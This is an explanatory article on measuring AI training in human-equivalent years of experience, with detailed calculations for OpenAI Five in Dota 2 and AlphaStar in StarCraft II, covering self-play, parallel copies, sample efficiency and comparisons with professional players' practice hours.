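# Human-equivalent years of experience as a measure of how fast AI learns

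## How machine training is converted into human years

Human-equivalent years of experience measure an AI system's practice by how long a person would need to get through the same play, driving or text at normal speed. OpenAI says that OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, had played about 45,000 years of the game against itself by April 2019. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives a figure of up to 200 years of play for each agent of AlphaStar, a program that beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI Five trained for ten months and AlphaStar for two weeks. These systems could be called fast learners because they needed only weeks or months, or slow learners because they needed more practice than anyone could fit into a lifetime.

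AI is described as both a fast and a slow learner, sometimes in the same work. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, concludes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar board games, learns much faster than people because it surpassed world champions after days of training, while people train for years. The same book lists the very large number of samples that current methods need for each new task among the main challenges on the way to general intelligence. Both statements are true because the first is based on training time and the second on the number of samples.

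### How a machine practises

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both relied on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. A neural network receives a description of the current situation and picks an action. A simulator then works out what happens next and returns a reward, which is higher when things go well. After many such steps, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. In Dota 2, the reward was based on quantities that human players also track, such as a hero's wealth, kills and deaths. The network began with random parameters, and OpenAI (2018) reported that its heroes at first wandered aimlessly around the map. Recognisable tactics appeared after several hours of training, and basic human strategies after several days.

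In self-play, a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it has opponents of similar skill without needing human players. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Its developers chose this mix to keep its play from collapsing into a single strategy. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played against a league of other agents, so it also needed no human opponents.

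A video game can run faster than real time when no person is playing. The program computes each frame from the last one and the players' inputs, so it can start on the next frame as soon as it has the next actions. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 24 small two-dimensional games at an average of 1.07 million decisions a second, using one machine with four graphics processors (GPUs). At one decision per frame and 60 frames a second, a person would need about five hours to play as many frames as that machine plays in one second.

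Much of that throughput comes from running many copies of a game at once and training one network on all of them. In the Dota 2 system, some machines each ran a copy of the game and collected experience, while a pool of GPUs used that experience to compute parameter updates, averaged the updates and sent the new parameters back. A network trained on a thousand copies learns from every game, whereas a thousand people who each play one game learn separately.

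### The conversion

The arithmetic has three inputs:

**years of experience = number of copies × speed-up × calendar time in years**

The speed-up is the number of seconds of play that one copy of the game completes per second of real time. Calendar time, or wall-clock time, is how long training takes in the real world. For example, a hypothetical system that trains for 30 days on 1,000 copies of a game, each running at 10 times normal speed, gets 1,000 × 10 × 30 = 300,000 days of play. Dividing by 365.25 gives about 820 years.

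The total in human years depends only on the product of copies and speed-up, so a developer can trade one for the other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five's training games ran at about half normal speed, because the same machines could then handle slightly more than twice as many games at once. In the invented example, 20,000 copies at half speed would yield the same 820 years.

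Researchers often start from a count of steps. A step is one cycle of observing and acting, and in most simulators it covers a fixed amount of simulated time, so multiplying the number of steps by the length of a step gives the total experience. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving network on 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, which is 2 billion seconds, or about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on a single consumer GPU, so the network accumulated driving experience about 37,000 times faster than a person could.

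The number of human years depends on what is counted as a copy. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used a simulator called Gigaflow that ran 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. A single network controlled every road user and learned from what happened to each of them. Their figure of 42 years of driving per hour is the sum of all the road users' time. Counting by worlds instead would give a figure many times smaller for the same training.

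### A machine's year and a person's year

A year in these figures means 8,766 hours of continuous practice, with no sleep, meals or days off. A professional who trains eight hours a day, every day, reaches 2,922 hours in a year, and an amateur who plays two hours a day reaches about 730. One machine year therefore equals three years of practice for the professional or twelve for the amateur. The invented system's 820 years equal about 2,460 years of full-time training.

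Machine years count continuous play, while people usually describe their own experience in years of practice, so the convention makes the machine's total look smaller than it is. PCGamesInsider.biz reported an estimate by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that people need up to 20,000 hours to reach professional skill at Dota 2. OpenAI Five was then playing 180 years each day, which Brockman put at 100 lifetimes of experience. In hours, 180 continuous years come to 1.58 million, about 79 times the human figure, so 100 was a fair rounding. But 20,000 hours at eight hours a day takes a person nearly seven years, and dividing 180 continuous years by seven years of practice gives a misleading ratio of only 26. Converting both figures to hours before comparing them avoids this mistake.

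### Three measures of one training run

Three common measures of a training run are calendar time, experience and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the invented system runs 2,000 copies instead of 1,000, its calendar time falls to 15 days, but its experience stays at 300,000 days.

| | 1,000 copies | 2,000 copies | 1,000 copies, network ten times larger |
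|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 30 days | 15 days | 30 days, given enough extra chips |
| Experience | 820 years | 820 years | 820 years |
| Training compute | 1 unit | 1 unit | about 10 units |

Doubling the number of parallel copies halves the calendar time needed to gather the same experience. The compute stays roughly the same, since the network processes the same number of steps either way. A larger network needs more arithmetic per step but adds no experience. The driving network of Cornelisse and colleagues had 650,000 parameters, while OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had about 159 million and so needed far more computation for each decision.

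Extra copies usually teach the network somewhat less than the first ones did, though the table assumes they teach it just as much. When Berner and colleagues made the batch (the amount of play behind each parameter update) eight times larger, the network reached a fixed early level of skill only about 2.5 times sooner, so it needed roughly three times as much experience to get there. Past some threshold, more copies may not shorten training at all. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to copies that all restart at the same moment and so produce nearly identical stretches of play. When the restarts were spread out, training time on two robot tasks kept falling as the number of copies rose beyond 6,000.

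Developers accept the extra experience because simulations can generate it quickly and they want training to finish sooner. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO generally needed the most interaction but often reached competitive performance in the least time, because it makes good use of many simulations at once. Systems that play Atari games have also come to train on more experience in less time. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compared DQN, a 2015 system that trained on 200 million frames of a game in 9.5 days, with MuZero, a 2019 system that trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. At 60 frames a second, that is 38.6 days of play for DQN (Dorner's text mistakenly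 gives 38.6 hours) and more than ten years for MuZero.

Using more fresh experience does not always make training faster, though. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one GPU, then ran the resulting controllers on real robots. Their algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, and with thousands of simulations running in parallel they train faster than PPO in wall-clock time. Learning from less fresh experience tends to require more compute. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods which learn a model of their environment and train inside it need little interaction but much more computation, so they can take longer to finish.

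### Sample efficiency and the experience gap

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Dorner writes it as a fraction:

**sample efficiency = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task)**

A sample here is one step of interaction. Dorner counts the samples needed to reach a fixed score, rather than comparing scores after a fixed number of samples, because twice the score on a game may not mean twice the skill, while needing twice the samples for the same score means half the efficiency. Sample efficiency is therefore defined for a particular task and performance level, not for an algorithm in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a method can also look sample-efficient merely because its simulator is simplified.

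The experience gap is the machine's hours of experience divided by the hours a person needs to reach the same level. If the invented system ends its 7.2 million hours at the level of a professional who needed 20,000, the gap is 360. Running more copies or using faster chips would finish the training sooner but would not reduce the gap.

Truong and colleagues measured something close to this on newly generated versions of small games. They gave 20 people 100 seconds on each of eight games, explaining only the controls, and then counted the training steps it took for either of two standard algorithms to match the average human score. It took 1 million steps on a clone of Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird through openings, and 81 million on a platform game called CoinRun. If a step is one frame and the games run at 60 frames a second, that is about 4.6 hours of play for the first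 game and nearly 16 days for the second, or roughly 170 and 13,500 times as long as each person played. On two of the eight games neither algorithm reached the human average, so the ratio is unknown.

These ratios are biased because the people started with prior knowledge and the networks started with random parameters. A longer test would not remove this bias. Someone playing a platform game for the first time already knows that things fall and that a gap in the floor is dangerous, but the 100 seconds in the denominator don't include the decades in which that person learned this. How far to correct for prior knowledge is disputed, and the choice greatly changes the size of the gap.

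### Human range and takeoff

The human range is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human expert. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, or the speed of that passage. Takeoff and the crossing of the human range can each be measured in calendar time or in experience. If the invented system overtakes beginners on day 12 and the best expert on day 30, it crosses the human range in 18 days, or about 490 years of play. With twice as many copies, and no loss in learning from running them in parallel, the crossing would take nine days but still about 490 years of play. Governments and rival companies would have half as long to react, though the learning algorithm would be no better.

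This compression works only where practice can be copied. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that the massive experience its methods consume can be impractical to gather outside a game or a simulation, and Dorner points out that machines acting in the physical world are often fragile, slow or costly. A robot that learns by handling real objects gathers experience in real time, and each additional copy requires another robot. A hundred robots working round the clock would need more than eight years to collect the 820 years of experience that the simulated system collects in a month.

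## OpenAI Five: 45,000 years of Dota 2

A developer can run many games of Dota 2 at once, on as many machines as it can pay for. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing enemy heroes and small computer-controlled creatures, and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. Each team can see only the ground near its own units and buildings, so players have to infer what the other team is planning. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

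OpenAI started with one-on-one play, and its program beat the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin in August 2017. OpenAI Five, the successor for full teams, ran five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. The copies could not send each other messages, but they all received nearly the same description of the game, about 16,000 numbers at a time. These numbers came from the game's programming interface, not the screen. Berner and colleagues explain that drawing every training game as images would have multiplied the computation many times. The interface also gave the network an advantage because it supplied everything at once, while a person has to click around the map to find the same information.

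### Restrictions, defeats and the win over OG

In June 2018 OpenAI Five played a simplified version of Dota 2 in which both teams used the same five heroes, out of about 115, and nobody could turn invisible. The program could not yet handle wards, which reveal parts of the map, or Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop, whereas the normal game gave each team a single courier that opponents could kill. OpenAI lifted most of these restrictions over the next two months. The two that remained by 2019 were a pool of 17 heroes out of 117 and a ban on items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules still determined which items to buy, which abilities to improve, and how the courier moved.

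Berner and colleagues list these results against human teams:

| Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4 wins |
| August 5, 2018 | Team of Dota 2 commentators | 2 wins, 1 loss |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | 2 losses |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 wins |
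| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4 wins |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3 wins |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 wins |

The two defeats in late August came at The International, the game's main annual tournament. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Six days earlier, OpenAI had begun training with a single courier. The extra couriers had constantly brought healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when a human team would have had to retreat. OpenAI thought the program needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted parts, and did not blame the defeats on the courier change. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* describes both human teams trapping the bots for fun in places they could not escape.

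OpenAI mostly responded by training for longer. It was already using most of the project's computing power to train one network, so there was little else to increase. It also enlarged the network at the end of August, from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. In April 2019 the program beat OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had played at The International, though the older version had trained on an earlier edition of the game, which put it at a disadvantage.

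### From frames to updates

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the network chose an action on every fourth frame. Each step covered 0.133 seconds, and a full game took about 20,000 steps. CPUs ran the games, one pool of GPUs computed the heroes' actions, and another computed the parameter updates. The machines running the games sent their records every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, without waiting for a game to finish.

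Each update used a batch of 1 to 3 million steps. A batch of 2 million steps holds about 74 hours of play, and the system processed a batch of about that size every two seconds.

The reward put numbers on what experienced players regard as good play. Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points, and dying cost a hero 1. A unit of gold was worth 0.006, and destroying one of the enemy's outermost towers was worth 2.25 to each hero. The system then subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward, so one side's gain was always the other side's loss. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes grow so strong during a game that late rewards would otherwise have swamped early ones. A setting called team spirit, written τ, governed how far heroes shared their rewards:

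**hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward**

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. The low value early on made it easier for the learning algorithm to identify which hero's action had led to a reward.

This detailed reward gave the network human knowledge of the game, which reduced the experience it needed. To measure this, Berner and colleagues trained a network that was rewarded only for winning or losing. They rated skill on TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scores 0 and a player with a lead of 8.3 points wins about 80% of games. A simple hand-written bot that could beat beginners scored about 105. The network without the detailed reward reached 155, but it needed far more play to get there than a network with it. In an earlier one-on-one experiment, OpenAI found that training without the detailed reward took about ten times as long.

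### What the published years count

OpenAI's June 2018 figure of 180 years of play a day counts each hour of a match as one hour, even though five copies of the network each get an hour of practice with their own hero. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also gave the figure per hero, which is 900 years a day. Counting all ten heroes in a match would double that to 1,800.

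Playing 180 years in a day is about 65,700 times real time. If the games ran at half speed in 2018, as they did in the final system, OpenAI would have needed about 131,000 games running at once. It was using 128,000 processor cores, which would be about one game per core. Simpler games can now be run in bulk on far less hardware. By 2025, six consumer graphics cards could train a network on roughly 12,000 years of an online multiplayer game in 80 hours, or about 3,600 years a day.

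The totals fit the daily rates, although the last one at first appears not to. Quartz reported in June 2018 that one version had trained for four weeks and gained more than 5,000 years of experience, and 28 days at 180 years a day is 5,040 years. OpenAI (2019) reported about 10,000 years over a month and a half by The International, which is about 220 years a day. It also reported 45,000 years over ten months by the match against OG, at an average of 250 years a day. At that rate, 45,000 years would take 180 days, but ten months is about 300.

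Berner and colleagues explain that the program trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and reverts. OpenAI's average is therefore per day of training. Over the 287 days from the start of the run on June 30, 2018 to the match against OG, the average was about 157 years a day. In a revert, the developers discarded recent training and went back to an earlier saved network. The 45,000 years presumably exclude play from the discarded training, so the machines probably generated more than the published total.

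Between The International and the match against OG, experience grew 4.5-fold and training compute 8-fold. Much of the difference came from the larger network, which needed more arithmetic for every step of play. The published compute total, about 770 petaflop/s-days by the time of the match, covers only the GPUs that computed the updates. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) Those GPUs accounted for roughly 30% of the cost, and most of the rest went to running the games and choosing the actions.

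### A hundred lifetimes a day

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the bots gained 100 human lifetimes of experience a day, but by "lifetime" he meant a playing career. He estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to reach professional skill. *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* gives the full range, while BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk Trained For Thousands* gives only the lower figure. With an 80-year lifespan, a day of training equals a little over two lifetimes.

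| Experience | Hours | Careers of 20,000 hours | Careers of 12,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day in June 2018 (180 years) | 1.58 million | 79 | 131 |
| Whole run, counted by games (45,000 years) | 394 million | 19,700 | 32,900 |
| Whole run, counted by hero (225,000 years) | 1.97 billion | 98,600 | 164,000 |

The experience gap for OpenAI Five is therefore about 20,000 to 33,000 if each hour of a match counts once. Counting each hero's time separately would multiply the gap by five, and one reason to do so is that a person practises with one hero at a time. Counting by match is safer, though, because the five copies of the network took part in the same fights and received almost the same information, so the network probably learned less from five heroes in one match than it would have from five separate matches.

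Both counts leave out what professionals learn from other people. By June 2018, OpenAI Five often gave up its own safe lane, the route across the map that a team can most easily defend, to take over the enemy's. The commentator Blitz said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when Team Liquid, a professional team, told him about it. The network had no access to other players' discoveries and had to find the tactic through self-play. A professional's 20,000 hours thus draw on many thousands of hours played by others, and counting those hours would shrink the ratio by an unknown amount.

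The 17-hero limit makes the 45,000-year figure understate how much more experience OpenAI Five needed than humans, because professionals learn a much larger part of the game. Early in training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI trained for several weeks with pools of up to 25 heroes, the system's play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players, and the company went back to 17 before the match against OG. OpenAI guessed that possible causes included too small a network and too little training time for the new heroes.

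In a post that Packt Hub (2019) reproduces, Brockman also compared the program to an insect. He said it had been "trained on an evolutionary timescale" and could handle some unexpected situations by instinct, but could not quickly pick up new skills. If so, the 45,000 years are more like the evolution of a species than any number of careers.

### Rerun: the same skill with less practice

OpenAI kept changing the program while it trained, because the game's publisher released new versions and OpenAI's developers added heroes, items and inputs. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken too long, so the developers used a method they called surgery. They copied the old parameters into a network of the new shape, set up to play as well as before, and continued training. They did this more than twenty times in ten months.

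After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from random parameters, using the final version of the game and the program. Training lasted from May 18 to July 12, 2019, and used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five used. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Based on its settings, Rerun played about 7,400 years of Dota 2, if the system used each step once, as OpenAI intended. Each new version of the network took 32 updates on batches of 983,040 steps, or about 49 days of play, and the run reached about version 56,000. The total is a sixth of OpenAI Five's and equals 3,300 to 5,400 human careers. The original network practiced for about 37,000 more years than Rerun but levelled off at a lower skill.

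Most of the 45,000 years therefore resulted from developing the program while training it. Those years were still partly useful, because Rerun depended on the environment and settings that the developers had arrived at during the longer run. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of the twenty major changes would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

The two runs also crossed the human range at very different speeds. In May 2018 an early version of OpenAI Five was evenly matched with a team of OpenAI employees who ranked near the median of Dota 2 players, and it took eleven more months to beat the world champions, OG. Rerun went from random play to a TrueSkill rating of 210 in 13 days and 258 in 42 days, slightly above the 254 of the version that beat OG.

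### Spending experience to save time

OpenAI could have used less gameplay if it had trained for longer, because a batch eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster in its tests. Berner and colleagues applied this ratio to Rerun, which used the larger batch, and estimated that training with the smaller batch would have taken five months instead of two.

With an eighth as much play per update, that slower run would have needed about 2,300 years of experience instead of 7,400, which is still equal to 1,000 to 1,700 human careers. In effect, OpenAI used about 5,000 extra years of simulated Dota to finish three months sooner. These figures are rough because the tests covered only the early part of training. Larger batches seemed to help more as skill rose, so the slower run might have taken longer than five months and saved less experience.

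Another way to save experience would have been to learn from the same play several times. The researchers tested this by running games on fewer machines while keeping the number of updating machines the same. Using each step of play two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. Each update needed only a half to a third as much fresh play, but training took about twice as many updates, so the total amount of play hardly fell. At about six uses per step, the network stopped improving at a rating below 75, worse than the hand-written bot. Producing nearly twice as much play as the updates could use improved learning slightly. Berner and colleagues write that this dependence on fresh data "underlines how sample inefficient" their algorithms are.

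Game data also became outdated quickly. At first the machines sent each game only after it ended, when the earliest moves could be hours old and the network had changed thousands of times. Updates based on such old data were often useless or harmful. In a controlled test, a delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a run of many months, slowed learning considerably. In the final system the data was at most about one version old. The researchers also tried making the updating machines wait for completely fresh data. This produced about as much learning per version but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

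In 2019 OpenAI said that one of its next challenges was to reduce the amount of experience needed. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to language models, using much less experience. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, worked through about 6 years' worth of tasks during reinforcement learning, and that future runs will need about 10,000 years' worth. However, R1 had already trained on a vast amount of text, while OpenAI Five started from scratch.

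### What players found

From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the bots or alongside them in an event called Arena. The bots did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same opponent. In the competitive games, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and won 42. People abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, sometimes before play had begun, and OpenAI counted these as wins for the bots. Leaving them out lowers the bots' win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%.

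GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Players then pooled what they had noticed on Reddit and Discord. The Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström said of the bots, "They are not learning, but we humans are." Brockman told Vice's *We Will Win* that the successful teams exploited every weakness, including the scripted parts of the program, built up resources gradually and never took a fair fight.

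One team beat the bots ten times in a row. *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the streak to consistent split-pushing, which means attacking several lanes at once to spread out the defenders. Such success was rare, and the people who beat the bots in competitive play were mostly very strong. Their average solo rating was 6,500, and OpenAI had earlier placed 5,500 at the 99th percentile. Brockman concluded that nobody had found easy tricks like those that defeat hand-programmed bots.

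GamesBeat reported that people played 10.7 years of Dota 2 with or against the bots during Arena, about as much as the system generated in 12 minutes of training. Both figures count each player or hero separately. The 39,356 participants averaged about two and a half hours each, or roughly 11 years in total, and 12 minutes of training yields about 10 years only at the per-hero rate of 1,250 years a day. By the same count, OpenAI Five had played about 225,000 years against itself without learning to counter split-pushing reliably, a weakness that human players, who already knew the game well, found in four days.

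## AlphaStar: 200 years for one agent, thousands for the whole system

OpenAI Five was a single network that learned from all 45,000 years of its training matches. AlphaStar was a population of networks that trained against each other. DeepMind's figure of 200 years is the most that any one network played in the January 2019 version. In the stronger version published in *Nature* later that year, the whole population played roughly 13,300 years.

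In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight until one has lost every building. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. As in Dota 2, players see only what is near their own units. A typical game lasts about ten minutes.

### The first version

After imitating recorded human games, AlphaStar's network beat the game's built-in Elite bot 95% of the time. Copies of this network then played each other in a league for 14 days, with each agent training on 16 TPUs (Google's AI chips). In December 2018, agents from the league beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both 5–0.

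The conditions favoured AlphaStar. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and TLO normally plays Zerg. Like OpenAI Five, they also received the details of every visible unit at once, without moving a camera around the map. MaNa later beat a prototype that used a camera and had trained for only seven days.

Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, explained that DeepMind's figure of 200 years meant about 10 million games of ten minutes each, which comes to about 190 years. He said it was the maximum in the league, since not every agent had trained for that long. The longest-trained agent practised about 5,200 times faster than real time, while agents that joined the league late or stopped early played less. DeepMind gave no total for the league.

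### Why AlphaStar needed a league

An agent that trains only against its current self can keep cycling through the same strategies. It might learn an early attack, then a defence against it, then a greedy build-up that beats the defence but loses to the early attack, which the agent has forgotten how to stop. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league meant to prevent this in the *Nature* version of AlphaStar. The league trained 12 agents at a time, of three types.

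DeepMind's goal was to produce three main agents, one for each race. They played about a third of their games against each other's latest versions and most of the rest against saved copies of past league members, with more games against the copies that beat them most often. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters played against saved copies of all league members to find strategies that no league member could beat. Unlike the main agents, exploiters sometimes restarted from the imitation network. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 distinct players.

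Smaller experiments, with one race and one map, show what the exploiters added. Skill was measured in Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about 84% of games. A league of main agents alone scored 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' score to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Pure self-play scored 1,519, nearly as high as the main agents alone, but it forgot more. On average, it won 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with about 70% for agents trained against the main agents' mixture of opponents.

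### Working out the total

The *Nature* version played all three races, had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking system. Its ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg put it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

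Vinyals and colleagues do not say how many years of play this took, but a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong estimates it from their description of the training system:

**12 setups × 25,000 new steps a second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years**

Each setup, the group of machines that trains one agent, generated 25,000 × 0.369 = 9,225 seconds of play every second, or about 25 years a day. Over 44 days, that makes about 1,110 years for one agent and 13,300 for all twelve.

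| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setups | 12 | Stated |
| New steps per second in each setup | 25,000 | Inferred from 50,000 processed steps, each used twice |
| Play per step | 0.369 seconds | Stated as an average; inferred to hold for every agent throughout training |
| Training time | 44 days | Stated |

The second input is the weakest. Vinyals and colleagues write that each setup processed about 50,000 steps a second, and that incoming data was stored and "replayed twice". The essay takes this to mean that the system used each step twice in all. If it used each step once and then replayed it twice, the total falls to about 8,900 years. If all 50,000 steps were new, the total rises to about 26,700 years.

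The processing speed has some independent support. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a partial reconstruction of AlphaStar by the Chinese company Tencent, deduces that each main agent processed about 46,000 steps a second. It bases this on the number of players created in 44 days and the rule that the league saved a copy of each main agent every 2 billion steps. That speed gives about 12,300 years.

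The 0.369 seconds is the average time agents chose to wait before looking at the game again. This wait may have been longer early in training, when the agents still played much like the people they had imitated. In a similar collection of human games, players acted about once every 0.54 seconds, and a step that long would raise the total to about 19,500 years. The 13,300 figure is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two.

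The 1,110-year figure conflicts with an estimate Vinyals gave at the time in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, that the *Nature* version had played for roughly 200 human years. The first version's longest-trained agent had already played that much in 14 days. At the same rate, 44 days would give about 630 years, or about 1,260 if doubling the TPUs per agent from 16 to 32 also doubled the rate of play. Both are proportionally closer to 1,110 than to 200, so Vinyals was probably repeating the earlier figure.

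The estimate also shows roughly how much play each stage of improvement took. After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of players. After 27 days in the league, or about 680 years of play for each main agent, it was in the top 0.5%. After another 17 days and 430 years of play per agent, it was in the top 0.2%.

### One agent or all twelve

The right total to compare with one professional's hours is 1,110 years, the practice of one main agent, because a network's parameters change only through its own training. The professional's opponents have also practised for years, but nobody adds their hours to the professional's.

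However, DeepMind trained the exploiters only to make the main agents better, and they account for nine of the twelve setups, or about 10,000 years of play. Reproducing AlphaStar with the same method would require that play too, so 13,300 years is the better measure of what the method needed. A person who masters one race might reasonably be compared with a third of the system, about 4,400 years, although the agents of each race also learned from playing the other two.

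Much of the exploiters' practice did not carry over to any network that DeepMind sent to play people. Han and colleagues estimate that main exploiters restarted about once a day, after some 25 years of play, and league exploiters every two days on average, after about 50. They point out that the league exploiters still kept up with main agents that had been improving for weeks. The main agents probably took so many more years because they needed an answer to every strategy in the league, while an exploiter can win with one.

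### The human games

AlphaStar also learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At ten minutes a game, they contain about 18.5 years of play. Each recording shows two players, so the total is about 37 years if each player's time counts separately, as it does in the 13,300-year figure.

The human games were useful in three ways. The network first learned to predict what the players did. During reinforcement learning, it then paid a penalty whenever its choices moved away from those of the imitation network. Main agents also received rewards for following the build order and choice of units from a randomly selected human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses one at a time, on one map with Protoss against Protoss:

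| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human games was worse than the game's built-in Very Easy bot, which scored 418 on the same scale. Each run of reinforcement learning lasted 10 billion steps, or about 117 years of play at 0.369 seconds a step. Reinforcement learning that started from imitation scored only 84 points more than imitation alone. Most of the later gain came from keeping the agent close to human play while it practised.

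This is because good strategies in StarCraft are hard to find by accident. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it builds them badly and wastes them. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to carry out a precise sequence over thousands of steps, which random variation almost never produces. Human games already contain such sequences. Some learning is still possible without them, since according to David Silver, another of the project's leaders, an early agent trained entirely by self-play beat the built-in bots using basic strategies.

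Adding the human games hardly changes the count, since they are 0.14% of 13,300 years and less than 2% of one main agent's practice. But a beginner learns much more from an hour of a skilled player's recorded games than from an hour of their own play, because the skilled player has already spent years finding out what works. Counting those years too would make the total enormous, and a count of a professional's practice hours also leaves out what they learned from others. The clearest way to report AlphaStar's experience is to list both 18.5 years of other people's games and 1,110 years of its own for each main agent, because leaving out the human games would suggest that it learned from nothing.

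Imitation also needs surprisingly few games. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained three copies of a different StarCraft II program's network on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 human games, respectively. With the same settings, all three peaked at just over 70% wins against the Elite bot. The smallest set holds about 32 days of play. Larger sets helped only when the researchers also used a larger batch for each update.

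Training on human games alone did not bring a network to AlphaStar's level. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on 1.4 million such games, more than 30 years of play, with no new practice. The best agent beat an earlier imitation network in 90% of games and reached an Elo of 1,578 on the paper's own scale, where the final AlphaStar scored 2,968. Some of that difference is due to computing power, since the final AlphaStar used several orders of magnitude more.

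### Compared with a professional

Published accounts of how professionals practice mostly cover games other than StarCraft. According to Intel's *The Daily Regimen of Players in Professional Gaming*, Counter-Strike and League of Legends professionals spend six to eight hours a day on team practice and several more practicing on their own. Ten hours a day for ten years, with no days off, is 36,500 hours, or a little over four years of continuous play.

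| Play | Years | Hours | Ten-year careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, longest-trained agent | 200 | 1.75 million | 48 |
| *Nature* version, one main agent | 1,110 | 9.7 million | 270 |
| *Nature* version, all twelve agents | 13,300 | 117 million | 3,200 |

A professional is a fair comparison for the *Nature* version because TLO's Battle.net rating of 6,336 was slightly above AlphaStar's best of 6,275. Business Insider's *Professional video game players practice up to 17 hours a day* gives the extreme for League of Legends, and at that rate the multiples fall by only about 40%. If 20,000 hours are enough, as Brockman estimated for Dota 2, the multiples nearly double, and one main agent's practice equals about 490 careers.

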